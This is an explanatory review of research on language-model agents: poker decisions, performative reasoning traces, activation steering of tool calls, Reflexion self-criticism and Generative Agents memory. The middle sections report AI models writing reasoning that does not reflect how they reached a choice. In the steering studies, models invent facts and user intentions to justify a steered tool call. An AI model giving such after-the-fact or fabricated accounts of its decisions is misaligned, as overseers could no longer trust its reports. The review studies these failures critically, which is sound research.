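The large figures are mostly due to mistakes by the program. An agent that writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the program often took the wrong one as its decision. When the agents stated a decision explicitly, they almost always carried it out.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision, so the decision could be compared with the reasoning. Over 791 decisions, it chose the reference action 60.6% of the time. In 65% of the errors that Wang could interpret, the agent gave plausible numbers and the correct rule but made a decision that didn't follow from them. Another 19% came from a badly wrong estimate of equity, and the remaining 16% were borderline.

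In one example, the agent estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly worked out that it should raise if its equity was above 0.30. It then wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30, and called.

The 65% is a share of errors only, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Misapplying the rule accounts for at most about 26% of all decisions. This is still far more than the 1.8% or less for the step from conclusion to action, so in this experiment most of these failures occur before the agent states its decision.

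The design probably makes the step from conclusion to action look more reliable than it would be elsewhere. The agent wrote its decision immediately before the action, so it only had to repeat a word. An agent that doesn't state its decision in this form might follow its reasoning less closely. The prompt also supplied the rule word for word, so the agent could state it correctly without understanding it.

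The reference is also a crude guide to poker. Calling with a moderately strong hand can be sensible, so some of the agent's "errors" may have been reasonable play that broke an oversimplified rule. But even in those cases, the agent failed to follow the rule it had just written down.

Wang also found that putting the rule in a prompt didn't improve play. This is weak evidence that the difficulty lies in applying the rule rather than remembering it, because the prompt allowed no written reasoning and didn't match the scoring. The prompt's instruction was to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, but the reference action was a raise if the margin was above 0.05, so an agent could follow the prompt by calling and still be marked wrong.

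A simpler game gives a similar result. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) asked Gemma2 27B to choose repeatedly among several options with unknown payoffs. The model first had to calculate a score for each option by adding a bonus for rarely tried options to the option's average payoff so far. It identified the highest-scoring option in 89% of its calculations, but often chose another one. The experiment compares the calculation directly with the choice, so it doesn't show which of Wang's two steps failed.

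In 97% of the poker misapplications, the agent should have raised according to its own numbers but did something more passive. Arithmetic mistakes should sometimes have made it too aggressive as well. Wang attributes the passive choices to cautious wording that overrode the comparison. Another possibility is that the model was already likely to call before it made the comparison, and wrote "not significantly above" to justify calling. Wang didn't test this, but other researchers have looked for choices that come before the reasoning.

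### Answers that come before the trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions. At each stage of a trace, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing an early answer, and by asking another model to read the text and judge whether it had reached a conclusion. A trace is *performative* if the probe or the forced answer predicts the final answer well before the other model can do so from the text, because the model being studied keeps writing as though it were working out an answer it would already give.

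The measure is the difference between how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate as the trace went on. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the probe detected it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, a broad test of mostly factual questions, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the effect was smaller on the harder questions but did not disappear.

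In one MMLU trace, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning started. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term in the question, then went through all four options three times. In another trace, about the output of a line of Python code, the model first favored the Python 2 answer. It then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

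Some signs of doubt in the text also reflected real uncertainty. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe had not been highly confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when such a sentence appeared and when the prediction changed.

Probe results need careful interpretation, because a probe may detect the word a model is about to write rather than its decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate on the way to a correct answer. In a small Qwen model, a probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was easier to identify than the upcoming candidate, so the problem doesn't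 affect every probe.

Forced answers provide a partial check, and in *Reasoning Theater* they gave much the same results as the probes. The grid-world dates also came from forced answers. When Okcu and colleagues looked only at cuts made before the trace had proposed any move, the preference for one action sharpened in almost the same way.

### Changing the decision and reading the justification

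An early signal could predict a choice without causing it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether such a signal affects an agent's decision to call a tool. They used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A probe reading the model's activations before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with a score above 0.9 for each model on each benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe may have detected only whether one of the available tools suited the request, so the researchers also changed the activations.

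They averaged the activations that preceded a tool call, μ₊, and those that preceded no call, μ₋, and took the difference as a *steering vector*:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's original activation, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each direction.

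| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Call became no call (%) | No call became call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | on | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | off | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | on | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | off | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | on | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | on | 58 | 79 |

The paper's abstract reports that 7% to 79% of decisions flipped, but with reasoning on, the rate was at least 11% at the strongest setting and as low as 3% at a weaker one. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to the direction associated with tool calls.

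The traces often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked the agent to play "Baby Shark", but the agent's only tool set the volume. The unsteered agent explained that it couldn't play music. The steered agent noted the same mismatch, suggested that the user might want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

Two other models classified how the steered traces differed from the originals. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering pushed Qwen3-4B into a call on When2Call. In 53 of those, the trace contained invented facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call. When steering flipped the model away from a call, the trace more often became long and hesitant. These categories partly reflect the task, because when no tool fits the request, almost any argument for calling one has to rest on something invented.

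This is good evidence that a model can write a justification for a choice that something outside the text has influenced. It is weaker evidence that the model had already chosen before the trace began. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but kept adding it while the model wrote. The vector could therefore affect every sentence of the trace, and those sentences could affect the decision. This would explain why, in every row of the table, steering Qwen3-4B worked better with reasoning on. If the trace only justified a decision already made, turning reasoning on should make little difference.

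*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar justifications in smaller models that answered yes-or-no questions. After being steered toward an answer, one model supported it with the claim that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. Before the reasoning began, probes predicted the answers almost perfectly for some tasks, but scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written steps generally helped the most. Steering had little effect on the one reasoning model tested.

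Their results also show that a different trace can override a model's early answer. When the task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history, the probe scores were between 0.988 and 1, so the models already leaned strongly toward one answer before they wrote anything. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with one that argued for the wrong answer, each of the five models changed its answer more than half the time.

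A model that writes its own trace may seldom override such a tendency. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a very short opening of the trace usually determined whether a model refused or complied with a request, and later reasoning rarely changed that decision.

Training can also produce a model that decides late in its reasoning trace. Mendi and Bent probed the activations of a model they had trained on their group-conversation task. For most of the trace, the probe predicted the decision little better than the text of the conversation did, and its score rose to 0.976 only at the end. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, so the model could decide without a trace when it had to answer immediately.

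## Reflexion: written self-criticism after a failed attempt

A ReAct agent's thoughts last for one attempt. If the attempt fails and the program resets the environment, the agent starts again from the same prompt. With Reflexion, the agent writes a few sentences about what went wrong and what to do instead, and keeps them for the next attempt.

### How Reflexion works

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divide the agent into three parts: an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that explains the failure. The actor and the self-reflection model are both language models, and in ALFWorld the actor is a ReAct agent. The evaluator can be another language model, a hand-written rule, a set of software tests or a comparison with the correct answer. The parts work together as follows:

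1. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory τₜ.
2. The evaluator scores it, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ), often as just success or failure.
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier reflections, and writes a new one.
4. The program stores the new reflection. The memory holds only the most recent ones, usually one to three.
5. The program resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

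Shinn and colleagues compare Reflexion to reinforcement learning, with written advice replacing updates to the model's weights. A failing score after 30 actions doesn't show which action was the mistake, so the self-reflection model has to infer that from the trajectory.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, then finds a mug on desk 1, where there is also a lamp. It picks up the mug and writes that it now needs to find a lamp, starting with desk 1. The command to go there does nothing, presumably because the agent is already there. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, but writes that it has found one and tries twice to switch it on.

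In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first. In the second attempt it goes straight to desk 1, but then writes out the same plan as before, to take a mug and then find a lamp. It picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and completes the task.

The agent took the mug first both times, so its diagnosis was wrong. The useful part of the reflection seems to have been the lamp's location, which was already in the record of the first attempt.

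### The results

In ALFWorld, the evaluator was a rule that marked an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. An agent built on GPT-3 that wrote reflections solved 130 of 134 games over 12 consecutive trials. The baseline agent was reset under the same rule but wrote no reflections. It stopped improving between trials 6 and 7 and finished about 22 percentage points lower.

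The table shows results from across the paper, in percent. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems.

| Task | Baseline | Baseline score | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Repeated attempts | about 75 | 97 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 with search | Repeated attempts | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval, Python | One attempt | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | One attempt | 60.0 | 68.0 |
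| MBPP, Python | One attempt | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | One attempt | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | One attempt | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The doubled score on LeetCode is a rise from three solved problems to six. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections were not helpful. They suggest the task needs more varied exploration than Reflexion produces. A weaker open model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion.

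### How much comes from trying again?

As described earlier, repeated attempts raise an agent's success rate even if it learns nothing between them. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so if the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, its expected score after k attempts is the average over all tasks of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 75 games on each attempt, and no chance of solving another 25. It will solve about 38 games on the first attempt, 66 within three and 74 within six, and then level off at 75. The ALFWorld baseline's results level off in roughly this way. Reflexion solved most of the games that the baseline's repeated attempts had not, so extra attempts alone can't explain its result there.

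But the baseline agent also started each attempt knowing nothing about the room. In the mug example, the objects were in the same places after the reset, so any record of the first attempt would have helped. Shinn and colleagues observe that memory lets the agent search a room thoroughly over several trials.

Reflexion tested agents on a version of HotpotQA in which the prompt already contained the relevant Wikipedia text. One agent re-read its most recent attempt before trying again, and another also wrote a reflection. The agent that wrote a reflection answered eight more of the 100 questions correctly. This comparison is closer to a test of the criticism itself, although the agent with the reflection also had more text to work with.

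Re-reading a failed attempt may also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents built on small models become more likely to make a call after seeing it fail. Showing them a different failed call removed most of this effect, so the models were largely copying what was in the prompt. If larger models do the same, reflections may help partly by counteracting the tendency to copy the old answer.

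### Knowing when to try again

Between attempts on HotpotQA, the program compared the agent's answer with the correct one. The agent was told to try again only when its answer was wrong, so it never risked changing a correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, learning that the first answer was wrong also reveals the right one.

Models do much worse without this help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models had difficulty correcting their answers without outside feedback. *Self-Contrast* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, and found that none improved significantly when asked to check and revise their own work on mathematics problems and translations.

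On one set of mathematics problems, reflection corrected 48 wrong answers, made 52 right answers wrong and left 269 wrong. If someone had told the model which answers were wrong, it could have made the same 48 corrections and left the 52 right answers alone, so the score would have risen without any improvement in the reflections. Where an answer stayed wrong, the model had usually either insisted that it was right (53.5% of cases) or given different criticisms each time it checked (45.3%).

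*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that models performed significantly worse on HotpotQA when prompted to reflect. On medium-difficulty questions, reflection helped when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong, but often hurt when at least half were right.

In the programming tasks, the agent had no access to the official tests, so it wrote up to six of its own. Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of this test feedback and the written reflection separately, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, in the programming language Rust.

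| Own tests | Written reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 (60%) |
| No | Yes | 26 (52%) |
| Yes | No | 30 (60%) |
| Yes | Yes | 34 (68%) |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its code was correct, so it kept editing and, according to Shinn and colleagues, made the code worse. Test results without a written explanation brought no gain. These results fit the view that reflections help by turning feedback into a plan, but each difference of 8 points is only four problems. Even if the full version solved all 30 problems that the base model solved and four more, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

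Poor tests may also explain the loss on MBPP. There, 59% of the solutions that failed the agent's tests were correct, so the agent had many opportunities to replace correct code with wrong code. Shinn and colleagues instead blame tests that approved wrong code, since 16.3% of the Python solutions that passed the agent's tests on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Those tests can explain why Reflexion didn't beat the single-attempt baseline, but not why it scored lower, because an agent that accepts a wrong first solution does no worse than the baseline. To score lower, it has to replace correct code or be unlucky with its first attempt.

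### Comparisons with a plain retry

In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then had them retry the ones they got wrong. In one condition the models learned only that they had been wrong, and in others they also received a reflection. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models.

| Model | First answer | Plain retry | With an explanation of the error | With six kinds of reflection |
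|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 87.6 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.6 | 48.1 | 65.5 | 67.2 |

Retrying alone accounts for almost half of GPT-4's gain with an explanation and nearly all of Gemini's. On a plain retry, GPT-4 corrected 41 of its 214 errors, or 19%, which is no better than guessing blindly among five options.

The larger gains are poor evidence that self-criticism helps, because the models saw the correct answer while they wrote their reflections. Renze and Guven deleted the answer from the reflections afterward, but acknowledge that the remaining text could still point to it. The models also retried only the questions they had answered wrong, so their scores could not fall.

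*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a task with no answer key. The models had to invent or find questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting but wrong answer, without reusing any from the published test. Three language models judged the results, and their joint verdicts agreed only moderately with human raters. Each model then replaced its rejected questions under four conditions. In one it was simply told to retry, and in the other three it could use keywords, an explanation or step-by-step instructions that it had written about its errors.

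The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, and a statistical model estimated the gain at 21.6 percentage points. But this average includes the plain retry, so it doesn't measure the effect of reflection alone. The retry did about as well as the keywords and the instructions. Explanations did better overall, though the advantage was not significant in six of the eight individual models. Reasoning models gained no more than the others.

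Of 567 failed replacements, 484 (85.36%) failed in the same way as the original. That would be about 61% of all replacements if the models retried every rejected question in all four ways. Most failures fell into a few categories, so random failures would have matched the original category 74.69% of the time, about 11 points below the observed rate. The match rate was 88.8% after a plain retry and 84.4% after an explanation, so reflecting on an error did little to stop a model from repeating it.

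In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and reasoned that it was not part of the test, although it is. After reflecting on the rejection, the model gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

### Withholding reflections from an agent

These studies used questions and puzzles, where a model gets little new information between attempts. An agent in an environment sees the result of every action, so it has more to reflect on. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with plain retries on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small computer-control tasks. Both versions of the agent shared the same first attempt at each task and could make up to five more. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

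| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion raised the scores of two models and lowered those of the third. The largest gain was 16 points, on WebShop (95% confidence interval 8 to 25). Reflection can therefore help newer models on the benchmark where Shinn and colleagues gave up. Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, so extra computation may explain some of the gain.

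A second experiment separated writing a reflection from reading it. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini wrote a reflection after every failure, but before each new attempt the program randomly showed or withheld the stored reflections. Bai and colleagues varied the probability of showing them and compared these runs with runs in which the agent always or never saw reflections.

On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of the games when it always saw its reflections and 74.6% when it never did. On HotpotQA, the figures were 49% and 50%. Retrying without reflections raised the HotpotQA score from 36% to 50%, whereas in the original Reflexion experiments it had not helped the agent answer any of the questions it first got wrong. The highest ALFWorld score, 81.3%, came from hiding the reflections a quarter of the time, but its final lead over the other two conditions could have been due to chance.

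The reflections did change the agent's behavior. In the runs with random draws, the agent exactly repeated its failed sequence of actions in 37.6% of ALFWorld attempts without reflections and 10.9% with them. On HotpotQA, the rate fell from 20.0% to 4.9%. Bai and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive, but since chance decided when the agent saw its reflections, they are good evidence that the text affected its actions. Most of the new sequences also failed, which explains why the reflections changed many actions but few final scores.

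The agent solved 15 ALFWorld games only with reflections and 13 only without them. Any two sets of attempts would differ somewhat by chance, but one WebShop example suggests how a reflection can do harm. The agent without reflections tried a different product on its second attempt and succeeded, while the agent with them stuck to its account of the first failure and was still failing at the sixth attempt.

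Bai and colleagues designed an alternative, VEX², to avoid this. After a failure, the model proposes several approaches and divides the remaining attempts among them. VEX² did better than plain retries for all three models on both benchmarks, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. The improvement may come from considering several approaches, but VEX² also gives the model the number of attempts left, which Reflexion does not.

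### Wrong and mismatched reflections

A reflection can also mislead an agent if its diagnosis is wrong. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Reflex* that the model that failed also writes the criticism. If a tool returned a plausible but false result, the model rarely questions it afterward.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for such errors in public logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. In 16 of the 50 games that needed reflection, at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections from these 16 games named the object in the task. In one game, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine but wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave.

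The researchers then ran the 16 games again and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, though the same two had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It did not solve any of the other 14 in ten attempts. Dixit and colleagues take the two games as proof that false memories can do harm.

Two games are very few, and the paper contradicts itself about the rest. It reports that the original agent solved none of the 16 games, but also that the agent needed an average of 7.6 trials to solve them. If the agent did solve them, it eventually did so with reflections about the wrong object, in games it couldn't solve without memory. Naming the right object wasn't enough either, since GPT-4o-mini did so in all 142 of its reflections and solved only two of the 16 games.

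A correct diagnosis seems to matter more. *BenchTrace* (2026) finds that agents were significantly better at avoiding a failure if they had noticed it, located the step where it happened and identified the cause. Locating the step alone was associated with worse avoidance. These are correlations, and failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid.

Swapping reflections between tasks tests their content more directly. *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to use reflections, compares reflections written for the problem at hand with identically formatted ones written for other problems. In one example, a geometry problem came with advice to consider arithmetic modulo 7. Models learned faster with the matching reflections, so the format alone doesn't account for the benefit. But irrelevant advice can also distract a model until it learns to ignore it. A comparison with meaningless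 filler would separate the benefit of useful advice from the effect of distraction.

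## Generative Agents: memory, reflection and planning in simulated people

A Reflexion agent writes about its past after it fails at a task. The simulated people in Generative Agents have homes, jobs and neighbors but no set task, and their memories, reflections and plans are meant to keep their behavior believable from one day to the next.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents in Smallville, a small town in a simple video game. They wrote a one-paragraph description of each agent. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. At each time step, a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) writes a sentence about what the agent is doing, which the game turns into movement on the map.

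### The memory stream

The program splits the paragraph describing an agent into separate statements, which become the first entries in the agent's *memory stream*. It then adds a sentence for everything the agent does or notices nearby, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Each entry records when the program created and last retrieved it.

The stream soon becomes too long for the prompt. The program therefore compares every entry with a query about the current situation and passes on only the entries with the highest scores:

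score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new entry, with brushing teeth at the bottom and a breakup at the top. To score relevance, the program turns the entry and the query into vectors and measures how closely their directions match. It rescales each score so that its lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set every weight α to 1.

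Suppose Isabella, who works at the café, has only three entries in her memory, and someone asks her what she is passionate about. The figures here are invented.

| Entry | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity to query | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.17 + 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Isabella and Maria are planning a Valentine's Day party | 24 | 7 | 0.60 | 0 + 1.00 + 1.00 | 2.00 |
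| The refrigerator is empty | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.59 + 0 + 0 | 0.59 |

If the prompt has room for only one entry, it will be the one about the party. Before rescaling, an entry's recency score falls only from 1 to 0.89 in a day, but rescaling stretches that small difference over the whole range. Retrieving an entry also resets its recency, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again.

Park and colleagues asked Isabella the same question after giving her a summary of everything she had experienced, and she gave a vague answer about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. When they gave her retrieved memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and mentioned the party.

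### Reflections and day plans

When the importance ratings of an agent's latest observations add up to more than 150, the program has it reflect. This happened two or three times a day, in four steps:

1. The model reads the 100 most recent entries and writes three questions they could answer, such as what Klaus Mueller is passionate about.
2. The program uses each question as a query and retrieves matching entries, which can include earlier reflections.
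3. The model writes five conclusions and cites the entries that support each one.
4. The program stores the conclusions in the memory stream, with links to the evidence.

One of these conclusions is that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Reflections change which acquaintance he says he would spend an hour with. With observations alone, he picks Wolfgang, whom he meets most often but only in passing. When he also has reflections, he picks Maria, who shares his interest in research.

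The model starts the day plan by writing five to eight broad items based on the agent's description and a summary of the previous day. Eddy Lin, a music student, plans to work on a composition from 1 to 5 pm. The model divides this block into hour-long pieces and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, so that Eddy has a snack at 4:00 and takes a short walk at 4:05. The plans go into the memory stream, where the program can retrieve them along with observations and reflections.

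At every time step, the model also reads the agent's new observations and decides whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. When John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves the fact that Eddy likes to walk there when he is thinking about music. The model suggests that John ask Eddy about his composition, then rewrites John's plan from that moment on.

Park and colleagues argue that agents need plans because without them Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, then again at 12:30 and 1:00. But the prompt in their example contains only his background and the time. A memory of having already eaten might have prevented the second lunch just as well, so the example doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of memory.

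### Ranking the answers

Park and colleagues evaluated the system by running it for two game days and then interviewing the agents. They asked 25 questions, five each about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. The questions included "Who is running for mayor?", "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" and "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?"

Four versions of each agent answered the questions, each with access to different parts of the memory stream. Crowdworkers wrote a fifth set of answers in the agent's voice after watching a replay of its two days and reading its memory stream. Then 100 other people each watched a replay of one agent, whose memory stream they could also read, and saw all five answers to one question from each category. They ranked the five conditions from most to least believable.

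The researchers converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games. It gives each condition a rating μ with uncertainty σ.

| Who answered | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with its full memory stream | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| Agent without reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 | 0.70 |

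In a separate test on the ranks, every difference between two conditions was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two.

Park and colleagues intended the crowdworkers as a check on basic competence, and had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers because they were incoherent or out of character. The workers' low rating therefore doesn't mean that the agents were more human than people. A believable answer can also be false. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Another agent described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the 18th-century economist of the same name.

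### The effect size of 8.16

Park and colleagues report that the full agent beat the agent with no memory by 8.16 standard deviations. They call this figure Cohen's d, which normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual cases. By convention, a d of 0.8 is considered large.

Generative Agents, however, calculates the effect size d using TrueSkill's σ as the standard deviation. This σ measures uncertainty about a rating, so it shrinks as more people rank the answers. With four times as many evaluators and the same pattern of rankings, σ would fall by about half and d would roughly double, although the answers would be no more believable.

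The published ratings don't yield 8.16 either. Dividing the 8.68-point difference by the average σ of 0.71 gives about 12. Dividing it by the uncertainty of the difference, √(0.72² + 0.70²), gives about 8.6, which mainly measures how sure we can be that the full agent ranks higher.

It is more informative to ask how often one agent's answers would beat another's. TrueSkill assumes that performance in a single comparison varies around the rating with a standard deviation β, so the probability that A beats B is

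P = Φ[ (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The usual setting for β is 25/6, or about 4.17. If the researchers used it, the full agent would beat the one without any memory about 93% of the time and the one without reflections about 69% of the time. The agent with plans but no reflections would beat the one with neither about 58% of the time, where 50% would be a toss-up. The effect of the whole memory stream is still large, but the effect of plans is modest.

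### Answers and conduct

Generative Agents removed the components cumulatively and in a single order, so it tested the effect of removing plans only in agents that already lacked reflections. Removing plans from an agent that still had reflections might have lowered its score by more than 1.24 points, or by less. The experiment covered four of the eight possible combinations of the three components.

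A more important limit is that the reduced agents never acted in Smallville. All the memories came from a run of the full system, and the researchers restricted access to them only for the interview. An agent interviewed without access to its plans had already followed plans for two days, and its observations recorded the results. The experiment therefore tests how an agent answers questions about its life, not how it would have behaved without the missing component.

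Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. They expect it to understate the true differences, since a reduced agent would not have done the same things over the two days. They may be right, but the design could also overstate the differences. An agent that had run without plans would have been judged against its own disorganized record, and its answers might have matched that record well.

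Some of the questions also depend directly on the text that the researchers removed. The evaluators could read in the memory stream what an agent planned to do at 10 am the next day. An agent without access to that entry had to guess, so its answer would look less believable. This is good evidence that the full agent used its plans to answer, but it isn't surprising that hiding them made a difference.

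No agent with a component removed was run through the 48 simulated hours, but later accounts have sometimes treated the result as a change in behavior. Du, for example, writes in a survey of agent memory that removing reflection made the agents' behavior degenerate into repetitive responses within that time.

Park and colleagues measured how agents behaved in the full system. At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party. After two days, 8 of the 25 agents knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party. For each agent who had learned the news, the researchers found the conversation in which the agent heard it. The number of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from about 50 to 222 of a possible 300.

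This party couldn't have been in the model's training data, so an agent that heard about it needed the stored conversation to mention it later. The content of memory clearly matters for facts of this kind. But the experiment didn't include a second town where agents lacked reflections or plans, so we can't tell whether those components helped the news spread.

The party also showed that an agent's answers can differ from its actions. Isabella invited twelve agents, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments. The other four said they were interested in the party, so an interview alone would have suggested that they would probably come, but they had made no plan to go.

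More memory could even make an agent's behavior less believable. Many agents chose the café for lunch at first, but as some learned about more places, they started going to the bar instead, which the researchers had intended for evenings.

### Simulating 1,052 real people

An invented character has no real behavior to compare with an agent's, so Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 real Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then put the complete transcript in a model's prompt, so the agent didn't depend on retrieval, and asked the model to predict that person's survey answers and choices in games.

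On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents predicted 68.85% of answers correctly. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81.25% of the time. The agents' *normalized accuracy*, which divides the first figure by the second, was 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political views reached 0.71, and those given a short self-description reached 0.70.

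The researchers then altered the transcripts for a random sample of 100 people. Randomly removing 80% of each interview lowered normalized accuracy to 0.79, so the agents still had more than half of their advantage over agents given demographic facts. Replacing the interview with a list of its main facts gave 0.83. This is good evidence that the information in the interviews mattered much more than their length or the participants' style of speaking.

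These are still predictions of answers, though the games are closer to behavior because participants played them for real money, for example by deciding how much to share with a stranger. In a 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues reran all the agents with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also excluded survey questions that nearly repeated the interview, which helps explain why the GPT-4o figure is lower here than in the original version. For the games, the table gives the average correlation between a person's choices and the agent's predictions.

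| What the agent knows | Survey, GPT-4o (%) | Survey, Opus 5.5 (%) | Games, GPT-4o | Games, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2 | 60.4 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Short self-description | 56.2 | 59.7 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Interview | 65.6 | 69.4 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3 | 72.8 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The interview raised survey accuracy by about nine points with either model. In the games, it helped GPT-4o slightly and made Opus 5.5 worse. Adding the survey answers further improved survey predictions but lowered the correlation in the games for both models. A memory can therefore make an agent much better at stating a person's views without making it better at predicting what that person does.

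However, the correlations for the games are a weak measure, because each one compares a single person's choices across only five games. An agent can score well just by knowing in which games people tend to be generous. The original version also measured the size of the errors and found no significant difference among agents given interviews, agents given demographic facts and agents given self-descriptions.

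Park and colleagues also had the agents take part in five social science experiments. The human participants reproduced four of the original effects. The agents with interviews reproduced the same four, but so did the agents with only a short self-description, which suggests that the long memory contributed little. The interview agents also exaggerated the effects. In an experiment on power and trust, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among the human participants and 2.97 among the agents.

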